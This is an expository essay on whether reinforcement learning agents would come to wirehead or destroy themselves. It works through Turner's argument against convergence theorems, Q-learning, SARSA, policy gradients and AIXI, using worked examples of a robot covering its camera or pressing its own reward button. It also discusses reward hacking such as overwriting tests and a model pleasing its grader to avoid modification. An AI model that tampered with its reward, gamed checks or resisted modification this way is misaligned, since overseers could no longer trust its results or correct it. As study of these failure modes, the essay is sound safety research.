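# Whether reinforcement learning agents would be drawn to wireheading and self-destructive actions

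## How reinforcement learning works, and what counts as wireheading or self-destruction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that scores its actions. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Training adjusts the program so that behaviour that brought high reward becomes more likely. Because the program learns only from the reward, it can sometimes score well by interfering with the reward instead of doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading, after James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiment, in which rats pushed a button to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

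An agent that learns by trial and error may also try something fatal. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that whatever keeps real agents from trying lethal actions will also keep them from trying wireheading. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of how a learner uses its reward.

### A robot that learns to tidy

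A household robot whose owner wants the toys off the living-room floor can illustrate reinforcement learning. The robot's control program is the agent. Everything the program cannot change at will is the environment, including the room, the toys, the stairs beyond the door and, by the usual convention, the robot's own wheels and camera. At each time step, the environment is in some state (where the robot stands, where the toys lie, how much charge the battery holds). The agent picks an action, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Suppose another small program uses the robot's camera to calculate the reward, which is 1 per step minus 0.1 for every toy in view. Children in the house scatter toys nearly as fast as the robot collects them, so the robot can at best keep the number in view down to four, for a reward of 0.6 per step.

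The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to probabilities of actions. When a toy is in reach, for example, a half-trained policy might assign 90% probability to closing the gripper and 10% to other actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the agent learns through changes to the network's weights.

A good policy has to look past the next reward, because rolling towards a toy earns nothing extra until the toy is in the box. What the algorithms try to raise is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted less:

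Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward from now counts for about 39 per cent as much as the next one. A reward of r at every step for ever gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so the robot's 0.6 a step gives a return of 6.

The value function gives, for each state, the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Value rises as the robot carries a toy towards the box, even though the reward may stay the same. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, but this doesn't guarantee that a given learner will ever find such a policy.

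To improve, the robot has to explore, which means taking actions whose consequences it does not yet know or which it does not currently rate best. Taking the action it rates best is called exploitation. With too little exploration, the robot settles for the first passable routine it finds, and with too much, it wastes time on things it already knows to be useless. The simplest method, called ε-greedy, has the agent take its best-rated action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, noted that this method was still common even though better ones existed. ε-greedy picks its random actions without regard to danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting the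 wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Learners also differ in how they use experience. A model-free agent learns directly from the rewards it receives, without predicting what the house will do next; after picking up enough toys, a robot becomes likely to close its gripper when it is near one. A model-based agent uses a model of the environment, learned or supplied by an engineer, to predict the results of actions before taking them. A model-based robot might therefore predict how covering its camera with a cloth would affect its reward without ever having touched a cloth, whereas a model-free robot would first have to cover the camera or do something that its network treats as similar. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a language model may learn from reward by a model-free algorithm and still have a great deal of knowledge about cameras, cloths and stairs from the text it was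 trained on earlier.

### Wireheading and specification gaming

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that hardware. The textbook picture leaves this out, treating the reward as arriving from outside, where the agent cannot touch it. The tidying robot's reward depends on a lens, a program and a stored number, all of them inside the house and some inside the robot.

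Wireheading is when an agent tampers with its reward signal, or with the information used to compute it, instead of doing its task. For example, a robot that gets a reward of 1 for each step in which its camera shows no toys could drape a cloth over the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the information that reaches a reward function, as the robot does, from tampering with the function itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of the second kind, in which a cleaning agent finds the memory address holding its reward and writes in the highest possible value.

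Specification gaming is scoring well through a flaw in how the task was specified, with the reward process left intact. If the owner had rewarded the robot for each toy it puts in the box, the robot could tip the toys out and put them back for more reward. The camera would still work, the program would be unaltered, and the count would be correct, so the flaw would be only in what the owner chose to reward.

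*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for this kind of failure in a small example. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the kitchen alone is worth 3 and cleaning the other two rooms is worth 2.5, but a cruder substitute reward, such as 1 per room, ranks these the other way round. In this example, the failure is possible exactly when the true and substitute rewards rank some two sets of rooms in opposite orders. It can happen without the robot interfering with anything.

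In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) offered a test for wireheading that works in many cases. An action is wireheading if it directly changes what the reward process observes, whereas an ordinary task action does so only by changing the world. Putting a toy away changes the camera's picture because the toy has moved, while a wireheading action changes the picture and leaves the toys where they were. Their own case is a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, so it can write nonsense and give itself full marks.

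Wireheading and specification gaming can look very similar. A robot can throw a blanket over the toys or over the camera, and the two actions differ only in where the blanket lands. Amodei and colleagues listed both as ways to game a reward and kept the word wireheading for tampering with the reward's implementation. By the definition above, covering the toys is specification gaming because it changes the room, while covering the camera is wireheading because it changes the measurement.

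One would expect a reward-maximising agent to choose the cloth, because honest tidying brings a return of 6 and the cloth brings 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Africa and Ting proved a general version of this for cases where a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while no honest action can yield more than some r below 1. In these cases, tampering now beats one honest step followed by the best possible play by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount rate. The proof is short, and I see no way to avoid its conclusion if the assumptions hold.

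 The result describes the optimal policy, though, and leaves open whether a learner that starts out picking up toys would ever reach it.

"Reward hacking" is a loose umbrella term for both wireheading and specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues used it that way, as did Africa and Ting, who counted wireheading as a subset. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that people have more recently also applied the term to a language model that cheats on a task in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code has to pass, whether or not any reward in training encouraged cheating. The vagueness matters in practice because wireheading and specification gaming need different remedies. Better-written rewards help against specification gaming, but they don't stop a robot that can reach its own camera from tampering with it.

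### Earning reward, reasoning about it, and preferring it

A policy can earn a lot of reward without representing reward. In the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, never finishing the race. This behavior was specification gaming and earned a high score, but it doesn't require the agent to have any concept of a score.

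*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about that grader guide what it does. The paper explicitly excludes the CoastRunners boat. In one test, the researchers ask a model for an odd number, while a note attached to the request discloses that the grader rewards even ones. They also hold that reward-seeking can vary with the setting, so a model might think about graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

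Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. If the tidying robot were a reward optimizer, it would always choose a messy floor with a cloth over the camera, which yields reward, over a clear floor with the reward program switched off. Turner added that such an agent need not contain any explicit representation of reward, so an agent could in principle meet his definition without reasoning about reward.

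Conversely, Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Such a model reasons about reward constantly, but it has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that no longer has power over it. It might well turn down reward that conflicted with its real aim, and it would then fail Turner's test.

High scores are therefore poor evidence about what a policy prefers. If the reward program gives reward only for a clear floor, a robot that cares about clear floors behaves the same as one that cares about reward. To tell which kind a robot is, we have to put it in a situation where clearing the floor and getting reward require different actions, or change what it believes about its reward.

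### Three kinds of self-destructive act

The problem of fatal actions is easy to miss in video games. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised agents, points out that an agent that loses an Atari game can play again, while a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake. A trap is a state from which an agent can never recover the return it could have had, and death is the clearest example. For the tidying robot, the trap is the foot of the stairs, and it can end up there for quite different reasons.

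One possible cause of the fall is a random trial. The robot is at the top of the stairs and its policy rates turning back as best, but the ε-greedy rule picks "forward" at random. Less random exploration, or a gate, would prevent the fall.

An agent may also destroy itself because it cannot foresee a danger. The robot takes the action it rates best, but the rating is wrong, perhaps because it has never encountered a polished step. More caution about random actions would not help. Experience can even mislead the agent, since one that is still working has only ever seen itself survive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which plans to maximize reward across all computable environments. The longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the risk of death on its present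 course comes to zero, whatever the true risk.

An agent may also choose a self-destructive act because ending the episode gives it a higher return. Suppose the owner changes the robot's reward to −1 for every step a toy stays on the floor and 0 once the floor is clear. Putting away the only toy takes ten steps, while reaching the stairs and falling down them takes two and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, putting the toy away gives a discounted return of about −6.5 and falling gives −1.9, so a policy that maximises return goes down the stairs. The robot already understands the stairs, so fixing its exploration rule or its knowledge would not prevent the fall. If the owner instead adds 1 to every reward the robot receives while it is running, tidying gives a return of about 3.5 and falling gives 0, so the same maximiser puts the toy away. Martin and colleagues proved that an ideal agent that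 knows its environment seeks certain death where it can if rewards are negative, and avoids it if they are non-negative.

Wireheading and death also differ in how easily an agent can learn from them. A robot that accidentally covers its camera keeps running and collects perfect rewards, so training can reinforce covering the camera. A robot that breaks by falling down the stairs learns nothing from the fall unless someone repairs it or the fall happened in a simulation that restarts. One question is therefore whether a practical learner, with limited time and a body or training run to lose, would systematically try such actions. The other is whether it would keep repeating one if it tried it and survived.

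## Convergence theorems and the exploration they assume

The theory of reinforcement learning seems to settle both questions through convergence theorems, which are proofs that a learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy if stated conditions hold. The tidying robot's optimal policy is to cover its camera, so a robot that met the conditions would end up doing that, whatever it did at first.

Turner replied to this in a short passage of *Reward is not the optimization target*. An AI that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, he wrote, so real general agents won't explore like that. He thought that the same restraint would keep them from trying wireheading, so that the convergence theorems have no bearing on them, "even in spirit." The argument is easier to test as four premises:

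1. A learning algorithm has a guarantee of reaching the reward-maximising policy only if it keeps trying every action, or if it sweeps through a full model of the world.
2. In the real world, trying every action kills the agent.
3. Workable general agents therefore restrict their exploration.
4. The restriction that spares them lethal actions also spares them wireheading.

Turner concluded that the theorems give no reason to expect wireheading. He didn't number his premises or mention the full model that premise 1 includes, although his example depends on one.

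Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, so we can check it against the theorems, which differ a good deal between algorithms. In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The theorems about those methods therefore matter most to his case, but he illustrated it with value iteration, which works quite differently.

### Value iteration and the far-away drug

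Value iteration is a planning algorithm. It needs a full model of the environment, which lists the expected reward for every action in every state and the probability of each state that could follow. The algorithm keeps a table with one value per state, usually starting at zero, and sweeps through the table again and again. At each state s it replaces the old value with

V(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

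The bracket contains the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm sets the state's new value to the highest total for any action.

Turner imagined an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. The first sweep gives a high value to the drug's location, and each later sweep passes some of that value to neighbouring states until it reaches the agent's home. After enough sweeps, Turner wrote, "you're traveling across the world to do cocaine."

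Suppose that staying at home gives a reward of 1 per step, while leaving means a 20-step journey with no reward, followed by a drug that gives 100 per step forever. With γ at 0.9, staying at home has the higher estimated value for the first 20 sweeps, because the drug's reward has not yet affected the estimate for leaving. On the 21st sweep, the estimates are 12.2 for leaving and 8.9 for staying, so the algorithm switches to leaving. The value of leaving eventually settles at about 122, compared with 10 for staying at home forever.

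Turner added that there is "no escaping it", which is slightly too strong when later rewards count for less. If the journey to the drug took 44 steps or more, the drug would be worth less than 10 to an agent at home, and the optimal policy would be to stay there.

The values settle because each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size. If γ is 0.9, an error of 100 is at most 90 after one sweep and 81 after two. In the lecture notes *Model-Free RL*, Cesa-Bianchi (2025) proves this property for a table of action values and uses it to prove that model-free algorithms converge.

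Value iteration involves no exploration. The agent doesn't need to act while the algorithm runs, because the information about the drug, or about a cliff on the way, comes from the model. Turner's point about lethal exploration therefore doesn't apply to his own example. Value iteration can't be used in the real world because nobody has a complete model of the world or a table with room for all its states. An agent with a partial model might still plan its way to a reward it had never received, which is a difficulty for premise 4.

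### Q-learning and the need to try everything

Q-learning does without the model. It keeps a table of action values, written Q(s,a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The bracketed term is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated next action. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

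Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards are bounded;
- the algorithm stores its values in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
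- for each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity (Σα = ∞) but their squares have a finite sum (Σα² < ∞).

A step size of 1/n on the nth trial of a pair meets the last condition. If the step sizes had a finite sum, an entry could move only a limited distance, and a bad initial guess might never be corrected. The condition on the squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. Since the step sizes are all below 1, their sum can be infinite only if the pair is tried infinitely many times.

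The theorem requires far more trials of each action than the "at least once" that Turner wrote of, because a few trials of a random outcome can be misleading. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, an average of 5 per press. There is a 60 per cent chance that ten presses all give nothing, and a learner that stopped there would go back to tidying, which gives 1 per step. More trials make this mistake less likely, but no fixed number rules it out.

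Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring infinitely many trials may seem strong, but said that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. This is the best support for the word "only" in premise 1, but it applies to a learner that knows nothing about its environment in advance. An agent that already knows two buttons are wired to the same circuit needs to test only one of them.

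Their proof also shows what happens to an action that the agent never tries. It represents each experience as a card that records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The cards are stacked in order on top of a card that lists the initial guesses. To find the value of an action, a player goes down the stack to the first card with that state and action and flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size for that experience. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps looking for another matching card.

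Watkins and Dayan showed that Q-learning's estimates are exactly the optimal values in this card game, which comes to resemble the real environment as the stack grows. If an action has no cards, choosing it sends the player straight to the bottom of the stack, so its value is the programmer's initial guess. For example, if the table starts with a 0 for pressing the reward button and the robot never presses it, the estimate remains 0.

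The infinitely many trials don't have to come from one agent's lifetime. Watkins and Dayan noted that one experience doesn't have to begin where the previous one ended, so the experiences could come from many robots, or from a simulator that restarts after every fall. The rule for choosing actions doesn't matter either, and even a purely random one works if it keeps reaching every state. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Turner's essay, conceded that no learner explores infinitely, but thought that simulations with resets come very close to letting a learner try each alternative from the same situation.

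Convergence is much harder to guarantee for a single agent with one life. Cesa-Bianchi proves it for one unbroken run of experience, but assumes a "communicating" environment, in which an agent that gives every action some probability can get from any state to any other. Death breaks this assumption because it is an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent with one life in a world where it can die. Optimality results for idealised agents such as AIXI have a similar problem with traps.

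### SARSA and exploration that fades

The Q-learning theorem covers only the table of values, so the agent may behave badly while the table is filling up. Engineers normally want the behaviour to improve as well. The algorithm SARSA (for state, action, reward, state, action) learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random actions. Its update differs from Q-learning's only in using the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best-rated action.

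Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that SARSA's values and behaviour both become optimal if exploration fades but never ends. The agent must take every action infinitely often in each state it keeps visiting, while the probability of taking anything but the best-rated action falls to zero. The proof also assumes that values are stored in a look-up table and that step sizes meet the same conditions as in Q-learning. One suitable rule is to act at random with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. Because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops trying any action, although the random trials become very rare.

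If one of an agent's actions is fatal, even very rare exploration will eventually kill it. Suppose a robot has three actions, one of which is to step off a ledge, and on its nth step it acts at random with probability 0.5/n, choosing evenly among the three. If it never rates stepping off the ledge as the best action, it has about a 28 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, about a 9 per cent chance of surviving a million, and zero chance of surviving for ever.

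If the robot acted at random with probability 0.5/n² instead, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of never stepping off, but its exploration would fade too fast for the theorem to apply. If it kept rating the same action best, it would have a better than even chance of never trying either of the others. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming, as Cesa-Bianchi did, that every state can be reached from every other.

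Many practical systems never phase out exploration. Singh and colleagues showed that when exploration continues under any of a family of rules that includes ε-greedy, SARSA finds the best policy available to an agent that keeps exploring at the same rate. In their three-state example, one route leads towards a state with a heavily penalized action. If the agent never explores, that route is slightly better, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9. If it explores on half of its steps, the other route is better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because the agent will sometimes take the penalized action by accident.

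A robot trained this way in a simulator would therefore tend to keep back from ledges, where a random step can greatly lower its return, but not from a reward button, since pressing one by accident raises its return. This difference in caution is a problem for premise 4.

### Policy gradients and neural networks

A robot with a camera can receive too many different images to store a value for each in a look-up table. The number of possible grey-scale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Real agents instead use function approximation, in which a network with far fewer weights than there are states computes the values or the policy. The network can then respond sensibly to images it has never seen. But changing the weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others, and the convergence proofs for tables don't cover this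 case. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

This failure can occur in a network with a single weight w that assigns state A the value w and state B the value 2w. A leads to B and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. If the learner trains only on the step from A to B, with a step size of 0.5 and γ at 0.9, its target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The update moves w halfway to that target, to 1.4w. This also raises B's value, which raises the next target, so the gap between A's value and its target grows by 40 per cent with every update. In a table, B would have its own entry, so updating A would leave the target unchanged and the gap would shrink.

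SARSA has a somewhat better guarantee. If its values are a weighted sum of fixed features and the agent changes its policy only between episodes, its estimates end up within a bounded region. They may keep changing within it, though, and the policy may not be good.

Policy gradient methods, the ones Turner's note covers, adjust the policy itself in whatever direction raises the expected return. In the tabular version, each action in each state has a score θ(s,a), and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to e^θ, a rule known as softmax. If J is the expected return, its slope with respect to one score is

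∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

This tabular version has been proved to reach an optimal policy in the limit from any finite starting scores, provided that its steps are small enough, it computes the slope exactly, and training begins in every state with some probability. These conditions are another way of making the agent try everything. Softmax never lowers an action's probability all the way to zero, and the spread of starting points covers states that the agent would otherwise never reach. Computing the slope exactly means averaging over everything that might happen, which takes a full model or unlimited experience. The result therefore fits premise 1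 well. It doesn't guarantee fast learning, however, because the slope is proportional to π(a|s), so each step barely changes the score of a very rare action.

For ordinary neural networks, the general proofs show only that the slope of the return approaches zero under suitable conditions, which can happen at a mediocre policy as well as at the best one. Changing a network's weights affects what the agent does in many states at once, unlike changing a table entry, which affects only one state.

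Suppose the reward button is across a gap in the floor, and the network can't make the robot more likely to try to reach it without also making the robot less cautious near every edge in the house. A small change in that direction makes the robot fall more often well before it makes the robot press the button more often. The return drops at first, so the training method keeps the robot tidying, even though a policy of pressing the button forever would produce a much higher return.

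In a comment under his essay, Turner called the focus on optimal policies a leftover from tabular methods on tiny toy problems. He was right that no general theorem guarantees a reward-maximising policy for the algorithms he had in mind. But using a neural network is enough to remove the guarantee, even for a robot that could never die and explored for ever. Premise 1 is therefore true of these agents, and the danger of lethal exploration adds little to the case for it.

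### A robot with a button and a ledge

We can calculate what happens without the guarantee in a simpler version of the tidying robot that has three actions. Tidying gives a reward of 1, pressing its own reward button gives 10, and stepping off a ledge gives 0 and breaks the robot, so every later reward is also 0. With γ at 0.9, tidying at every step has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, pressing the button at every step has a return of 100, and stepping off the ledge has a return of 0, so the optimal policy is to press the button forever.

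Suppose the robot acts at random on 10 per cent of its steps, choosing evenly among the three actions. As long as it never prefers the ledge, it has a 1 in 30 chance of stepping off at each step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is then (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent, which supports premise 2 for this robot. But while it prefers tidying, it also has a 1 in 30 chance of pressing the button at each step, so it is equally likely to press the button first or step off the ledge first.

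Now suppose the robot learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.5. It has tidied for long enough to value tidying at 10, and it still values the untried button at 0. After one press, the value of the button becomes

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.5

That is just short of 10, so the robot goes back to tidying. A second press gives

0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 10) = 14.25

The button is now its preferred action, and the value climbs towards 100 with further presses. (A constant step size breaks the condition on the squares, but in this world there is no randomness in the outcomes to average out.)

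To come to prefer the button, the robot must press it twice before it falls. Each time, the odds are even, so one robot in four comes to prefer the button and the other three break first. The survivors also go over the ledge, after 30 more steps on average. If a manufacturer pooled the experience of many such robots in one table and replaced the broken ones, the shared policy would be certain to switch to the button eventually, after an average of two robots had broken.

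With one life, the robot has no guarantee of finding the optimal policy, and small changes to its design can greatly change the outcome. If it never acts at random, it tidies forever, because the button's value stays at 0. If the programmer had started the button's value at 20, a common way to encourage a learner to try new things, the same robot would press the button on its next step and keep pressing it. If a fence blocked the ledge, the robot could only tidy or press the button. If it then kept acting at random on 10 per cent of its steps, it would press the button for the second time after about 40 steps on average, and the guarantee would hold again.

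Premise 1 is broadly correct, but it establishes only that the guarantee lapses, not that wireheading is unlikely. Conditions that are sufficient to produce an optimal policy don't determine what happens in their absence. Singh and colleagues made the same observation about learners that always take the action they rate best. Such learners lack the guarantee, yet they had produced what was then the world's best backgammon program, as well as very good systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts. Backgammon's dice add some variety even if the player doesn't explore deliberately, so the program's success doesn't show that exploration is unnecessary.

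Turner's phrase "even in spirit" is too strong. The learning rule in the Q-learning theorem still operates when the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, and in the example it needed only two presses. Turner accepted this in the same essay when he addressed what would happen if an AI hit its reward button while exploring early in training. He answered that the button should be kept out of reach until the AI could model the effects of pressing it.

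Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to the essay without relying on a convergence theorem. He agreed that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, generally won't find optimal policies, and he said his own view wasn't a theorem either. But he thought that if one policy does better in training than another, there is strong reason to expect training to produce the better one. Premise 1 doesn't refute this objection, but it does mean that anyone who expects wireheading has to argue, as Christiano did, from how training works in practice.

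## General agents in worlds with irreversible mistakes

Turner's second premise is that trying every action would kill an agent in the real world, and his third is that workable general agents therefore restrict their exploration. We can't use the convergence theorems to test either premise, because most of them assume that the world is ergodic, meaning that an agent can always get back to any state it has left. An ergodic world has no traps, so a house where a robot can fall down the stairs and break is not ergodic.

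Marcus Hutter and his collaborators have developed a theory without this assumption. They study agents that must cope with any environment a computer program could simulate, including ones where a single mistake ruins everything afterwards. Their theorems are relevant to both premises, but mostly apply to agents with unlimited computing power.

### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's definition of an ideal learning agent. It starts out not knowing which environment it is in, and gives every computable environment ν a starting weight

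w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Simple environments therefore start out as more probable than complicated ones. If a house with a dead button on the wall takes ten bits less to describe than the same house with a button that starts to work at step 1,000, the dead button starts out 1,024 times as probable. The ratio stays the same for the first 999 steps, because both programs predict the same experiences until then.

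As AIXI acts, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so that environments which predicted its experiences badly lose weight. After a history h of actions, observations and rewards, it follows the policy

π* = argmax_π Σ_ν w(ν|h) V_ν^π(h)

The formula gives the policy π with the highest value when averaged over the environments ν using the current weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

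No computer can run AIXI, and *Bad Universal Priors* and related work treat it as a theoretical standard. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action, although a program can do this for a version that performs within a small margin of AIXI. AIXI also can't represent the destruction of the computer it runs on, a separate difficulty known as the anvil problem.

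AIXI has no separate exploration rule such as ε-greedy. It tries something unfamiliar only if the expected benefit of finding out is greater than the expected loss. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as an automatic solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and notes that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. According to the paper, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments using AIXI's starting weights, but other agents may do better in a particular environment, including the real one.

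### What it means to be optimal eventually

A more demanding standard is that an agent should end up acting well wherever it happens to be. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. Let V* be the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

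V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history h grows longer. When the environment or the agent is random, this must happen with probability 1. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over its lifetime has to shrink to zero. An agent that blundered at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on for ever could be weakly optimal, since it would have made only 20 blunders in its first million steps, but it would not be strongly optimal if the blunders stayed equally costly.

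Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about learning that doesn't ensure the agent survives. Both definitions measure the gap from where the agent is now, so even a ruined agent can easily satisfy them. If the tidying robot lies broken at the foot of the stairs, every policy open to it earns nothing, so its own is as good as any. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that an agent counts as optimal even if it led itself into an inescapable "hell", and they thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps.

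Even so, strong optimality is hard to achieve. Suppose tidying gives 0.5 per step, a button on the wall gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Pressing the button three times in a row lowers the robot's value from 0.5 to about 0.36, so a strongly optimal robot must eventually stop doing this. Now imagine a second house that is identical until the robot stops, but where from then on the third press in a row, and every press that follows it without a break, gives 1. Pressing the button continuously would now be worth 0.81, but the robot never presses it three times in a row because it has seen no difference between the houses, so it isn't strongly optimal in the second one. Lattimore and Hutter used an argument of this kind to prove that no agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment.

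Their proof covers deterministic agents, whose actions are fixed by their history. An agent that acts partly at random can keep starting such runs of presses, but less and less often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct Inq, an agent that is strongly optimal provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted as it ages. In 2015, Leike and Hutter had listed strong optimality as impossible, based on the 2011 theorem.

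Lattimore and Hutter showed that no program can be even weakly optimal without using randomness. Someone can write an environment that runs a copy of the program, predicts its next action, and gives a reward of 1 for doing anything else. The agent then gets 0 forever, while a policy that always took a different action would get 1 each time. They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal. Their result means that many agents that could be built would lack this guarantee even if nothing could harm them.

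### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it isn't, and extended the result to any agent that plans in the same way from a fixed set of starting beliefs. The main idea of his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows how this happens. An agent can take a safe action that always gives 0.5, such as tidying, or press a button that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It starts with a 1 in 2 belief that the button will never work, a 1 in 4 belief that it works from the beginning, and smaller probabilities for each later starting time. With γ at 0.9, tidying for ever is worth 0.5. Pressing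 once at the start, and going back to tidying if nothing happens, is worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so the agent should try the button. But suppose that it presses at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever work has now dropped to 1 in 103, and another press is worth at most about 0.455. The agent goes back to tidying and never presses again. If the button starts to work at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward for the rest of its existence.

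Nothing in this example is dangerous. The agent gives up on the button because a press means a little less tidying and probably won't be rewarded, and it would reason the same way in a world without death. AIXI therefore fits premise 3's claim that a general agent restricts its exploration, but danger need not be the reason. The agent's choice also depends heavily on its beliefs, since it pressed the button willingly when it thought there was a 1 in 4 chance of success. By the same reasoning, an agent could try covering its camera if it thought this was likely to bring reward, while avoiding stairs that it thought were dangerous.

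### The dogmatic prior

An agent's prior is its starting beliefs. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, because an environment with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, since changing it adds only a limited number of errors. But for an agent that acts, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can determine how the agent behaves.

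They took an arbitrary computable policy, even a pointless one such as tidying only the left half of the room, and built an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there. They then mixed this environment with AIXI's ordinary beliefs in the proportions 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that deviating from the policy will reduce its reward to 0 forever.

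The value of disobeying is then at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, because the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobeying would earn it nothing, and it could earn at most 1 otherwise. If tidying the left half of the room is worth 0.3, AIXI tidies the left half. Experience can't reduce the weight on the threatening environment, because an obedient agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the threat were false. Leike and Hutter called such a prior dogmatic.

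The theorem applies only while the chosen policy's expected value, judged by the ordinary beliefs, stays above ε. If the value falls to ε, the agent may abandon the policy because it has little left to lose. But the designer can set ε as low as they like. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

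*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the warning to any agent that plans from Bayesian beliefs in a class of environments where mistakes can be permanent, if the agent's designer can freely reweight the prior. An important exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead as it ages, in the class of ergodic environments with finitely many states. These environments can't contain a lasting threat, because the agent can always recover.

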